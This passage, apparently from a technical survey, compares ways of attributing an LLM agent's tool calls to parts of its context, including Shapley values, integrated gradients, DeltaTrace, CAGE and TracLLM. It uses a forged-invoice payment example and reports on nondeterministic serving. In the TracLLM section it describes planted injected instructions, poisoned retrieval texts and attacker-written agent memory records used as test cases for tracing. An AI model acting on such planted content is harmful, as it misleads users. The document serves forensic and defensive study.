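Efficiency normally holds because the intermediate values cancel. For the order U, A, B, the contributions are v(U) − v(∅), v(U, A) − v(U) and v(U, A, B) − v(U, A). They sum to v(U, A, B) − v(∅) only if v(U) and v(U, A) each have the same value both times they appear. If the analyst reruns the agent for each term, the payment might appear in one run on U and A but not in the next, and the two v(U, A) terms would not cancel.

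The "Yes" entries for symmetry and the dummy property are weaker than they look, because Naudot and colleagues present both properties as conditional. Under the dummy property, a unit scores zero if the measured results with and without it are identical for every subset. When responses are random, these results will seldom be identical, even for a unit that has no influence. An irrelevant newsletter can therefore get a non-zero score without violating the property.

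Saving one result per subset restores all three properties, but it doesn't make the scores accurate. Suppose an analyst replays the payment agent once on each subset and records 1 if the payment appears and 0 otherwise. Only three subsets can produce the payment, each with probability 0.9.

| Replays that fail by chance | Probability | U | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
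| Only the one with U and B | 8% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the one with U and A | 8% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only the one with the full context | 8% | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Two or more | 3% | varies | varies | varies | 0 or 1 |

Every row satisfies efficiency. But the scores in the second row suggest that the agent relied on A and ignored B, although the documents are interchangeable. The standard deviation of A's score is 0.15, as large as the score itself. Naudot and colleagues warn that saved results can make a system seem less random to users than it is.

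They also consider running the model several times on each subset and averaging the results, which reduces the noise but doesn't restore efficiency if the analyst draws new samples each time the subset comes up. An analyst can combine the two remedies by saving the average of many replays for each subset and using it throughout. With 100 replays per subset, the standard deviation of A's score falls to 0.015, but this requires 800 runs for three units.

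The sliding window reduces the number of runs by calculating Shapley values within a few neighbouring units at a time while everything outside the window stays in place. Suppose the payment context consists of U, A and B in that order, and the window holds two units. In the first window, B is always present, so U gets 0.9 and A gets 0. In the second, U is always present, so A and B get 0.45 each. A's average over the two windows is 0.225, while B appears only in the second, so its score stays at 0.45. A and B are identical documents, but they get different scores because of their positions. If they were too far apart to share a window, both would score zero, as under leave-one-out.

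Naudot and colleagues tested the variants by giving GPT-4.1-mini a list of a patient's symptoms and asking for the likely disease. Each symptom was a unit, and the value was again the similarity between responses. As the number of symptoms changed, the version with saved results agreed most consistently with the standard Shapley value. Leave-one-out's agreement fluctuated noticeably, and a window of three was in between. From four to ten symptoms, running time grew exponentially for both full Shapley versions and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the window. Accuracy did not fall in proportion to window size, so Naudot and colleagues think the shorter running time may justify the lower accuracy.

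The reference scores were themselves noisy and came from new runs, so even a perfect method would have disagreed with them to some extent. This case also favours small windows, because separate symptoms rarely repeat one another the way emails and quoted replies do.

### Four reasons why scores change

Scores can differ between two calculations for at least four reasons. Repeating the whole calculation, as in the AgentSHAP test, combines the effects of the first three and leaves out the fourth.

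| Cause | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | Save one result per subset and repeat the calculation with new orders | More orders, or orders paired with their reverses |
| Random decoding | Replay the same context many times | Fixed-call scoring, or averages over many replays |
| Serving system | Repeat fixed-call scoring on an unaltered context | Deterministic serving |
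| Rewording of the input | Compute scores again on a version with the same meaning | More runs don't help |

Language models usually choose each token at random in proportion to its probability. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, point out that this makes an input token's influence hard to measure, because outputs can differ even when the input is the same. Replaying the full context many times shows how much the result varies with nothing removed. If removing part of the context causes a drop smaller than that variation, the drop is weak evidence that the part influenced the result.

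Fixed-call scoring avoids the problem if the analyst also keeps any reasoning before the call fixed. Alternatively, the analyst can set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable token, so replay misses effects too small to change that pick.

The serving system can make a model's output vary even at temperature zero. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different completions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

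A model's output can vary between identical requests because computers round numbers to limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable but does not remove these numerical differences.

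In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities, which is the effect that matters for fixed-call scoring. They ran prompts 50 times, changing the other prompts that ran alongside them. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was small for probabilities near 0 or 1, significant for those between 0.1 and 0.9, and greater with larger batches.

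The raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities varied by similar amounts everywhere, so very small probabilities are stable only on the ordinary scale. On a log scale, a shift in an improbable token's raw score changes its log probability by almost the same amount, and these shifts can add up over the many tokens in a call. When the context makes a call unlikely, log-probability scores are therefore likely to be noisier than the plain probabilities suggest.

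Attribution is also especially vulnerable to numerical error from prefix caching. Servers often save their computation for the beginning of a text and reuse it when another request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that this reuse can change the output even when the server handles one request at a time. An attribution run that removes the last email can reuse almost all of the saved computation, while a run that removes the first email can reuse very little, so the error could depend on a unit's position.

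Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the additions regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for another serving system, which can also repeat random sampling from a given seed. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic serving is still mostly limited to debugging and verification. Auditing a past tool call is that kind of work, so the slowdown may be acceptable if the auditor controls the server, but customers of a closed model usually don't. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time and provides a seed and a system fingerprint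 to help track changes.

Scores can also change when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed leave-one-out scores for single words before and after small edits, such as typos, deleted or shuffled words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. They tested six models on film reviews and news topics, for a total of 64,800 cases. Two were encoders, which read a whole text and output a label, and four were decoders, which write text token by token and are the type used in agents.

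Top-5 overlap is the number of words that appear in both lists of five top-scoring words, divided by the number that appear in either. If the lists share four words, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

| Model | Parameters | Top-5 overlap | Cases in which the top word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 110 million | 0.616 | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 125 million | 0.604 | 46.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 (decoder) | 7 billion | 0.849 | 14.7% |
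| Llama-3.1 (decoder) | 8 billion | 0.850 | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (decoder) | 14 billion | 0.866 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1 (decoder) | 70 billion | 0.894 | 8.3% |

The difference remained when Zhang and colleagues looked only at cases where the predicted label stayed the same. LIME was somewhat less stable than leave-one-out (top-5 overlap of 0.513 against 0.549), but that comparison covered only 180 cases with BERT on short film reviews.

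For encoders, deleting words changed the top-ranked word in 83% of cases, while synonyms and back-translation changed it in about 3%. Some of the changes after deletions must be correct, because the edit may have removed the top-ranked word itself, and a faithful method should then rank another word first.

The reason the decoders did better is less clear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from that of design, because the decoders were also at least 56 times as large as the encoders. Ties could also have contributed. If a model is so confident that removing any one word leaves the probability unchanged, every word scores zero. The study's suggested tie-breaking rule then puts the leftmost word first each time, so the ranking would look very stable but contain no information.

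All of these tasks were classification. There are many more possible tool calls than labels for a film review, and a typo in an account number can change the call. To test an agent in the same way, an analyst would have to write variants of its emails and policies that preserve every detail relevant to the call. If the scores then changed, they could still be faithful, because the model might have relied on different passages after the rewording. Averaging over many variants would give a steadier ranking, but it would describe how the agent typically responds to messages of that kind, and an investigator may need to know how it responded to the one it received.

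## Integrated gradients: the choice of baseline and of what is held fixed

Gradient methods work directly on the context that the agent received, without random subsets or replays. One run of the model and one backward pass give a derivative for every token. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but an auditor wants to know what a whole passage contributed. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information, to the real context. The scores depend on the choice of baseline and on which parts of the context are held fixed along the path.

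### From a slope to a score

Let f be the quantity to explain, such as the log probability of a call, and let xᵢ be the embedding of token i. Gradient saliency is the derivative

∂f / ∂xᵢ.

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so this derivative is a vector, and the analyst has to reduce it to one number. *AxBench* (2025), which applies gradients to vectors inside the model, adds up the absolute values, which loses the sign. Gradient times input, as *Noiser* (2025) defines it, multiplies the gradient by the embedding. The sum over the coordinates estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

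It often doesn't. Suppose each unit in the payment example has a dial that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the probability of the call is

f(u, a, b) = 0.9 · u · (a + b − ab).

This matches the earlier table whenever every dial is at 0 or 1. The slope for document A is 0.9 · u · (1 − b), which is 0 when the request and document B are fully present. So gradient saliency and gradient times input both give the documents zero, as leave-one-out does. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to find tokens for steering a model, calls this problem saturation. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a gradient is a useful substitute for a removal only if the model is roughly linear over the whole change, and ordinary training does not encourage this.

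IG starts from a baseline x′ and moves every embedding towards its real value in a straight line. The score of token i is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα,

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. For a smooth function, the scores satisfy the completeness identity

Σ Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

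In the payment example, the path from all zeros sets u = a = b = α. The slope for A is 0.9 · α(1 − α), which averages 0.15, and the slope for U is 0.9 · (2α − α²), which averages 0.6. These averages equal the Shapley values because of how this formula fills in the values between absent and present. A language model's output can vary in almost any way between two real embeddings, so its integrated gradients need not match its Shapley values.

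### Three baselines for one input

If two tokens have one-dimensional embeddings x = 1 and y = 3, and a model multiplies them, its output is f = xy = 3. An analyst might use the same baseline value at both positions.

| Baseline at both positions | f at the baseline | Score of x | Score of y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Every row satisfies completeness, but the last two rank x and y in opposite orders. With a baseline of 1, x equals its baseline value, so it doesn't change along the path and gets no credit. With a baseline of −1, x goes from −1 to 1 and averages zero, so the slope for y also averages zero and y gets no credit. Completeness is a check on the arithmetic for a given baseline, so the analyst can't use it to choose the baseline.

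Similarly, if the baseline is a real token, such as the end-of-sequence token, any copy of that token in the context scores zero regardless of its role.

### Models that have never seen an absence

For a passage in an email, the natural baseline would be an input that the model processes as the absence of text. Ordinary autoregressive models have no such input because they learn by predicting the next token of real text.

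| Baseline | What an ordinary autoregressive model has learned about it |
|---|---|
| Zero vector | Nothing, because no token has this embedding |
| Padding token | Nothing useful, because it only fills out short texts in a batch |
| End-of-sequence token | That the text is over |
| Mask token | Nothing, unless the developers also trained the model to fill in masked words |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a model that does have a trained baseline, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion language model, trained to reconstruct text after a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, has been replaced with mask tokens. The mask embedding therefore comes to represent "no information at this position", and IG can start from it. This helps more with the starting point than with the path. Nguyen, who also worked on Steerling, points out that a straight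 line between two embeddings passes through points that correspond to no real token. For example, the vector halfway between the embeddings of "mask" and "invoice" did not occur in any training text.

Researchers have tried several baselines for other models. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zero, mask, padding and average embeddings for RoBERTa, and warns that the scores are reliable only if the baseline is suitable. *AxBench* uses a single space character as the baseline.

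Findings on how well IG works also differ. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that IG "performs poorly for LLMs". In its example, IG from a zero baseline assigned most of the attribution to early tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered for whether the model would continue with "liberal" or "conservative". The paper traces this to the start of the path, where the inputs look least like real text but contribute most to the integral because the gradients are large. *GrAInS* found IG more reliable than the two alternatives it tried, plain gradients and gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. IG could outperform both and still do badly on long prompts.

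### DeltaTrace: two runs instead of a path

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the strange intermediate inputs by using only the endpoints. It runs the model once on the real prompt and once with all the tokens under study replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. The model's response is held fixed across both runs, so this is fixed-call scoring with a joint removal. The method then divides the difference in the response's log probability among the replaced tokens.

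To do so, it works backwards through the network and replaces each derivative with a secant slope, which is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input. Suppose an internal value rises from 0 to 4, and its output rises from 0 to 1 before levelling off. The derivative at 4 is about 0, but the secant slope is 0.25. When the network multiplies two changing quantities, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. For the single multiplication above, this gives exactly the scores in the table. The token scores can be negative, and they always add up to the measured difference.

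Two complete methods with the same baseline can still disagree. On the payment formula, with a baseline of zeros, DeltaTrace gives the request 0.45 and each document 0.225, while IG gives 0.6 and 0.15. If the network multiplied out the same formula as 0.9 · (ua + ub − (ua)b), DeltaTrace would give the request 0.675, document A 0.225 and document B 0, even though the documents are interchangeable. DeltaTrace depends on the order in which the network does the arithmetic, whereas IG depends only on the function.

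Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace with Qwen3-8B on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, including finding facts in long texts, following chains of variable assignments and answering questions that combine facts. They used a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked tokens and measures how quickly the response becomes improbable. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 tasks. On the variable chains, its top-ranked tokens included an average of 88% of the relevant text, compared with 30% for masking parts of the input separately.

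The deletion test is somewhat biased toward DeltaTrace because it replaces tokens with the end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. A test that removed tokens in another way might rank the methods differently. The comparison with annotated text doesn't depend on a replacement token, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### What the model's own words receive

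An analyst must also choose which tokens to vary along the path and which to hold fixed. Nguyen measured the effect of this choice on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, using the first 120 questions of a Natural Questions validation set. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and Nguyen applied IG to each generated token from a baseline of zeros. At first, every earlier token could receive credit, including those the model had just generated.

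| Part of the input | Share of absolute attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| The model's own generated tokens | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Much of the template's share of the attribution went to the token that begins every text. Models tend to direct spare attention to that token, so it receives attribution even though it carries no content.

Nguyen then held the generated words fixed by setting their baseline equal to their real embeddings. The words were still included in the calculation, but their embeddings didn't change between baseline and input, so they scored exactly zero. This substantially changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, not just their scores. Changing only the scale of the score also changed the ranking substantially. What to hold fixed and which scale to use are two of the five choices that Nguyen lists for any attribution.

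| Change | Rank correlation of prompt tokens | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Generated words fixed instead of scored | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Log probability instead of the raw score (logit) | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Probability instead of the logit | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Probability instead of log probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row may seem odd, because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. At any one point, their gradients differ only by a factor,

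∂p / ∂xᵢ = p · ∂ log p / ∂xᵢ,

and that factor is the same for every token, so plain gradients would give the same order. Along a path, however, p changes. The probability version gives most weight to the stretches where the output is already likely, while the logarithmic version also counts the stretches where it is very unlikely.

Attributions for a tool call also depend on whether they explain a logit or a log probability. A token's log probability depends on the logits of competing tokens as well as its own. Suppose a sentence in the system prompt raises the logits of `send_money` and every other tool name equally. Attributing the logit gives that sentence credit, but attributing the log probability gives it none for the choice among tools.

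### Jumps that the integral misses

Completeness requires a smooth function, and some language models aren't smooth. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, a router at certain layers sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. A slight change in the input can switch a token from one expert to another, which makes the output jump. Suppose f stays at 0 for the first half of the path, then jumps to 0.9 and stays there. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so IG gives every token zero, and the attributions sum to 0 instead of 0.9.

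Nguyen measured this error on 60 of the questions as the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output, divided by that change. When the router chose experts afresh at every step, the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Nguyen then made the model keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, and the error fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. At 200 steps, this lowered the error on 57 of the 60 questions. Short trials with two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, also gave large, erratic errors when the router chose afresh.

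The drawback of fixing the experts is that the scores describe a model that keeps using the experts chosen for the full context, even when the input is close to the baseline. If someone actually deleted an email, the router would choose experts again.

A large completeness error doesn't make the ranking useless, either. In deletion tests, the scores computed with free routing beat random orderings for 91% of the generated tokens. The completeness error was only weakly correlated (−0.26) with how well a ranking did. Random orderings are easy to beat, but the results suggest that an auditor shouldn't accept or reject a ranking on completeness alone.

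### When the reasoning gets the credit

The 29% attributed to the model's own words is not in itself a mistake. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective comes next, so they receive some of the attribution for "noir". The mistake is to conclude that "black" hardly mattered, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

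An investigator could easily make the same error with the agent that copied an invoice's account number into its reasoning. A gradient method may attribute the digits in the call mostly to the copy in the reasoning, because the model could read them most easily there. The investigator might then report that the agent made up the account number, when it came from a forged invoice two steps earlier. Nguyen's answers were at most 16 tokens long, while an agent's reasoning can run to thousands, so the share attributed to generated text could be much larger.

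Holding the reasoning fixed and scoring only the prompt doesn't solve this, because the invoice then gets almost no credit either. An analyst could instead explain the reasoning and the call together, as DeltaTrace does when it scores a full response. The invoice then gets credit for making it likely that the reasoning would copy its digits. But passages that shaped any other sentence of the reasoning also get credit, even if that sentence didn't affect the call.

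### CAGE: following the credit back

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose to pass on the credit that generated sentences receive. Their method, CAGE, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Score every earlier sentence, from the prompt or from the model, for its influence on each generated sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that they add up to 1 for each generated sentence.
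3. Hand the share of each generated sentence back to the sentences that influenced it, until all the credit has reached the prompt.

If A is the matrix of scaled scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is A(I − A)⁻¹. Here is an invented set of scores for the invoice case.

| Influence on | Request | Invoice | Reasoning sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning sentence | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
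| Tool call | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The usual practice ignores the last column, so the request (0.2) ranks above the invoice (0.1). CAGE divides the reasoning sentence's 0.7 between them, which gives the invoice 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 and the request 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with five underlying methods. In one test, the models solved arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE raised this fraction in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, though the gain varied by method.

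| Underlying method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, direct | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Integrated gradients, with CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time, direct | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time, with CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |

The method that replaces sentences gained a lot, while IG gained little. This measure also favours any method that spreads credit evenly, and it assumes that the model relied on each relevant sentence to a similar degree. The deletion tests are better evidence. In these, CAGE improved the result in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, by 11 to 16% on average.

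Step 2 discards some of the information an auditor wants. A policy that made a payment less likely gets a score of zero, and because the shares always add up to 1, they can't show that the model would have made the call whatever the prompt contained. When Walker and Ewetz left out the scaling and allowed negative scores, either influence grew from sentence to sentence until one sentence far outweighed the others, or positive and negative values cancelled out.

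CAGE also treats each sentence as a single block. Suppose the reasoning had included the sentence "This bill is overdue, so I will pay account 4471", and the agent had learned that the bill was overdue from a reminder email. The reminder would receive part of the credit for the account number, even though the email did not contain the number. Scoring tokens instead of sentences would reduce this mixing but take many more calculations.

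### Plain gradients and AttnLRP

Another alternative, layer-wise relevance propagation, keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules. It starts with the output score and distributes it backward through the network, using a separate rule for each kind of operation. AttnLRP is a version for transformers, the design behind most language models. Implementations compute it as gradient times input with altered derivatives.

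In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with plain gradients on 60 failures by small Qwen models in instruction-following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. They explained the difference between the logit of the wrong token and the logit of a better alternative. For a tool call, this would mean asking why the agent paid account 4471 rather than account 8820. The contributions of passages that made a payment likely in general would then mostly cancel out.

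To test the rankings, they masked the top tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures in which the wrong token lost its lead |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP (an earlier variant) | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

In one case, a user asked for a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without commas, and the model wrote a comma. Plain gradients pointed to "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP pointed to "not allowed" and "commas". AttnLRP's attribution is more plausible, and the masking results give some independent reason to think it is more faithful too. But they show only that the model stopped producing the wrong token, not that it then did the right thing. The comparison did not include IG.

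AttnLRP's advantage may not extend to longer outputs. In the DeltaTrace experiments, which explained whole responses, it had the worst deletion score of the seven methods on 4 of the 13 tasks. Explaining a single token is also possible only when the failure can be traced to one token. Tan and colleagues began with 300 failures on GAIA2, a benchmark for agents with contexts averaging about 12,000 tokens, and could use only 17% of them. They dropped most of the others because they found no single replacement token that would have put the agent back on course.

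## TracLLM, AttriBoT and AttnTrace: what attribution costs in a long context

An agent that works for hours can accumulate a far longer context than those in GAIA2. Suppose an analyst splits a 100,000-token context into 500 passages of 200 tokens each. Each time the analyst removes any of them, the model has to process the altered context, so the total number of tokens it processes is a reasonable first measure of the compute required.

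| Method | Runs of the model | Tokens read | Equivalent full readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 501 | 50 million | 500 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | about 10,000 | 500 million | 5,000 |
| Linear surrogate, 64 random halves | 64 | 3.2 million | 32 |

The Shapley figure is based on an assumed average context of half the full length, because the method adds passages one at a time. The count also leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the square of the context length, so the table understates the compute needed for full-length runs.

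The surrogate takes less compute than leave-one-out here because the analyst chooses the number of runs, but 64 runs are enough only if few of the 500 passages matter. On short documents, the surrogate can take more compute. Cheng and colleagues timed both methods on documents averaging about 37 units, and ContextCite with 128 removals took at least twice as long as leave-one-out.

Prefix caching reuses the saved computation for everything before the removed passage. On average, this halves the number of tokens that leave-one-out has to process, to 25 million. It also roughly halves the number for Shapley sampling, as long as passages keep their original positions. It barely helps the surrogate, because two random halves of a context usually differ within the first few passages.

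Batching, in which the server processes several altered contexts together, shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens processed. The removals don't depend on one another, so an analyst with enough hardware could run them all at once. In practice, memory limits how many can run together, because the server must store intermediate results for each long context.

### AttriBoT: fewer, shorter and cheaper runs

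*AttriBoT* approximates leave-one-out scores with three techniques that an analyst can combine:

1. **Cached computation.** The measured speedup from prefix caching was about 1.6 times, compared with 2 in theory.
2. **Hierarchical scoring.** The analyst removes whole paragraphs or sections, keeps the few with the highest scores and joins them into a shorter context. The analyst then removes single sentences from that context.
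3. **A proxy model.** A smaller model from the same family computes the probability of the large model's response. The analyst can use these scores directly, or use them to discard most of the context and then score the remainder with the large model.

In the 100,000-token example, an analyst might form 50 groups of ten passages and keep the top five groups. The first stage processes 4.9 million tokens and the second about 0.5 million, so the total falls from 50 million to 5.4 million. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one would also cut the compute per token by a factor of almost nine.

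The main experiments approximated Llama 3.1 70B's leave-one-out scores on about 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions about supplied documents. Contexts averaged 1,249 tokens for HotpotQA, 1,592 for SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and 4,116 for QASPER (questions about research papers). For each example, a statistical test identified the units of context with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. Each faster method was then judged by how near the top it ranked those units.

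Some combinations were more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and still ranked the units better than gradients, attention weights or semantic similarity. Attribution could then take about a thirtieth of the time the large model needed to write its response. ContextCite needed orders of magnitude more computation to match the exact scores equally well. That comparison is a little unfair because ContextCite estimates a passage's average effect with about half the context removed, so its scores would differ from leave-one-out even with unlimited runs. The experiments did not include Shapley values.

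### A small model in place of a large one

The main evidence for using proxy models is that, on HotpotQA sentences, leave-one-out scores from Llama 8B had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 70B, and scores from a 1B model had a correlation of 0.88. But most sentences hardly affect an answer and a few affect it a lot, so the correlation can be high even if two models' scores match only on those few.

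For an audit, the share of important passages that the small model misses matters more. When the 8B model picked ten sentences from a context of about 41, it included 85% of those that scored unusually high under the 70B model. Rescoring the ten with the 70B model could not recover the other 15%. Proxies from another model family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, did somewhat worse.

All of these tasks were question answering. The paper treats them as a reliable guide to other settings because many tasks can be posed as questions about a text, but it does not test whether that holds for agents. Question answering is probably fairly similar to filling in an argument of a tool call. Finding a reservation number in an email is much like finding an answer in an article, and models of very different sizes can do it. Deciding whether to cancel the reservation is less similar, because the agent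 has to weigh a policy against a request, and a small model might ignore the policy or refuse where the large one would act.

Another result suggests that the proxy may partly be finding relevant text rather than the text the large model used. On HotpotQA, the approximations stayed closer to the sentences human annotators marked than to the large model's scores. At a 300-fold speedup, agreement with the annotators fell by only about 10%.

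### TracLLM: searching for the passages that matter

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, start from Shapley values and use a search to avoid computing them for every passage:

1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than *K* groups. The default for *K* is 5, so the first round has eight groups.
2. Score each group as a single unit.
3. Keep the *K* groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
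4. Split the remaining groups in half and score them again, until each contains one passage.

With 20 random orders per round, the 100,000-token example needs roughly 1,400 runs and 20 million tokens, compared with 500 million tokens for ordinary Shapley sampling. The contexts shrink quickly enough that the total never exceeds the equivalent of about 200 runs on the full context, however finely the analyst divides the text. Leave-one-out needs about one full-context run per passage, so it should still take less compute for contexts of fewer than about 200 passages.

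Two adjustments make the search more sensitive. The first averages only the largest 20% of a group's marginal contributions, because a passage may matter only when certain others are already present. The second runs the search with three kinds of score and takes the highest for each passage. The scores are Shapley values, leave-one-out (multiplied by two) and single-text contribution, which is the probability of the output when the context contains only that text.

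After the first adjustment, the scores are still useful for finding passages, but they no longer divide the call's probability among them. In the payment example, document A contributes 0.9 in one-sixth of the orders and nothing in the rest. Its Shapley value is 0.15, but the average of its top 20% of contributions is 0.75. The other document also gets 0.75 and the request gets 0.9, so the scores add up to 2.4 for a call with a probability of 0.9.

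Most of the tests used planted causes. In one set, Wang and colleagues chose five random places in a long document and inserted an instruction at each to give a false answer. The documents averaged 11,214 words in MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, and 18,409 in NarrativeQA, whose questions are about stories. In another set, an attacker added five false texts to a database, and the context held 50 texts retrieved from it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, and each method listed five passages. The table gives the share of listed passages that contained planted text, with the average time per case in brackets.

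| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | HotpotQA, false texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 (192 s) | 0.21 (464 s) | 0.27 (27 s) |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 (456 s) | 0.71 (1,043 s) | 0.75 (146 s) |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 (411 s) | 0.78 (648 s) | 0.74 (170 s) |
| Single-text contribution | 0.94 (4 s) | 0.95 (5 s) | 0.77 (2 s) |
| TracLLM | 0.94 (404 s) | 0.96 (645 s) | 0.80 (135 s) |

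Ordinary Shapley sampling caught up with TracLLM when it used 20 orderings, scoring 0.95 on MuSiQue, but it took 1,876 seconds. On a synthetic context of 40,000 words, it took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

Leave-one-out did badly because the test put five copies of an instruction in the context, so removing one left four. The same design favors single-text contribution, which nearly matches TracLLM with about 1% of the computation. Ranking passages by how close their meaning was to the output's also did reasonably well, without running the language model at all. It scored 0.72 on MuSiQue, the same as ContextCite, presumably because the planted instruction contained the false answer. A good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method can explain an ordinary tool call.

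TracLLM's advantage is clearer when the output depends on two passages together. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, one planted text gave Bob's favourite phrase and another told the model to reply with that phrase. The five passages TracLLM selected included 95% of the planted text, compared with 14% for single-text contribution. TracLLM can also work without token probabilities. In this test, Wang and colleagues instead measured how closely the wording of each new output matched the original.

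In one experiment on an agent's actions, a healthcare agent planned its steps using 50 records from its memory, three of which an attacker had written. The strongest attack succeeded 93% of the time, but it never succeeded once the five records TracLLM listed were removed. The list therefore contained enough of the cause to stop the action. However, strings optimised to trigger an attack may be easier to find than a misleading sentence in an ordinary email.

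### What a search can throw away

A search cannot recover a passage once it has discarded the group containing it, so the result depends on how the search scores groups. Suppose the request is always present and the model makes a payment with probability 0.9 if the other requirements are met, and 0 otherwise. Let P be a policy, C a confirmation, and A and B two documents with the same account number.

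| What the payment needs | Effect of removing the group | Probability with the group alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and C, in separate groups | 0.9 each | 0 each | 0.45 each |
| A or B, in separate groups | 0 each | 0.9 each | 0.45 each |
| P and either document, all in separate groups | P 0.9, A 0, B 0 | 0 each | P 0.6, A 0.15, B 0.15 |
| P and either document, with P and A in one group | P and A 0.9, B 0 | P and A 0.9, B 0 | P and A 0.9, B 0 |

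A search that scores each text on its own discards both the policy and the confirmation in the first row. AttriBoT's hierarchical scoring keeps them, but it gives both documents zero in the second and third rows and may discard the account number. Hierarchical scoring worked well in HotpotQA, where the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. AttriBoT recommends deleting duplicated text before scoring. This is harder in an agent's context, because the second copy may be a sentence in the model's own reasoning, and deleting it changes the context in which the agent made the call.

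*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a version of TracLLM that takes the higher of only two scores, one for the group alone and one for its removal. This version works for the first two rows but misses both documents in the third.

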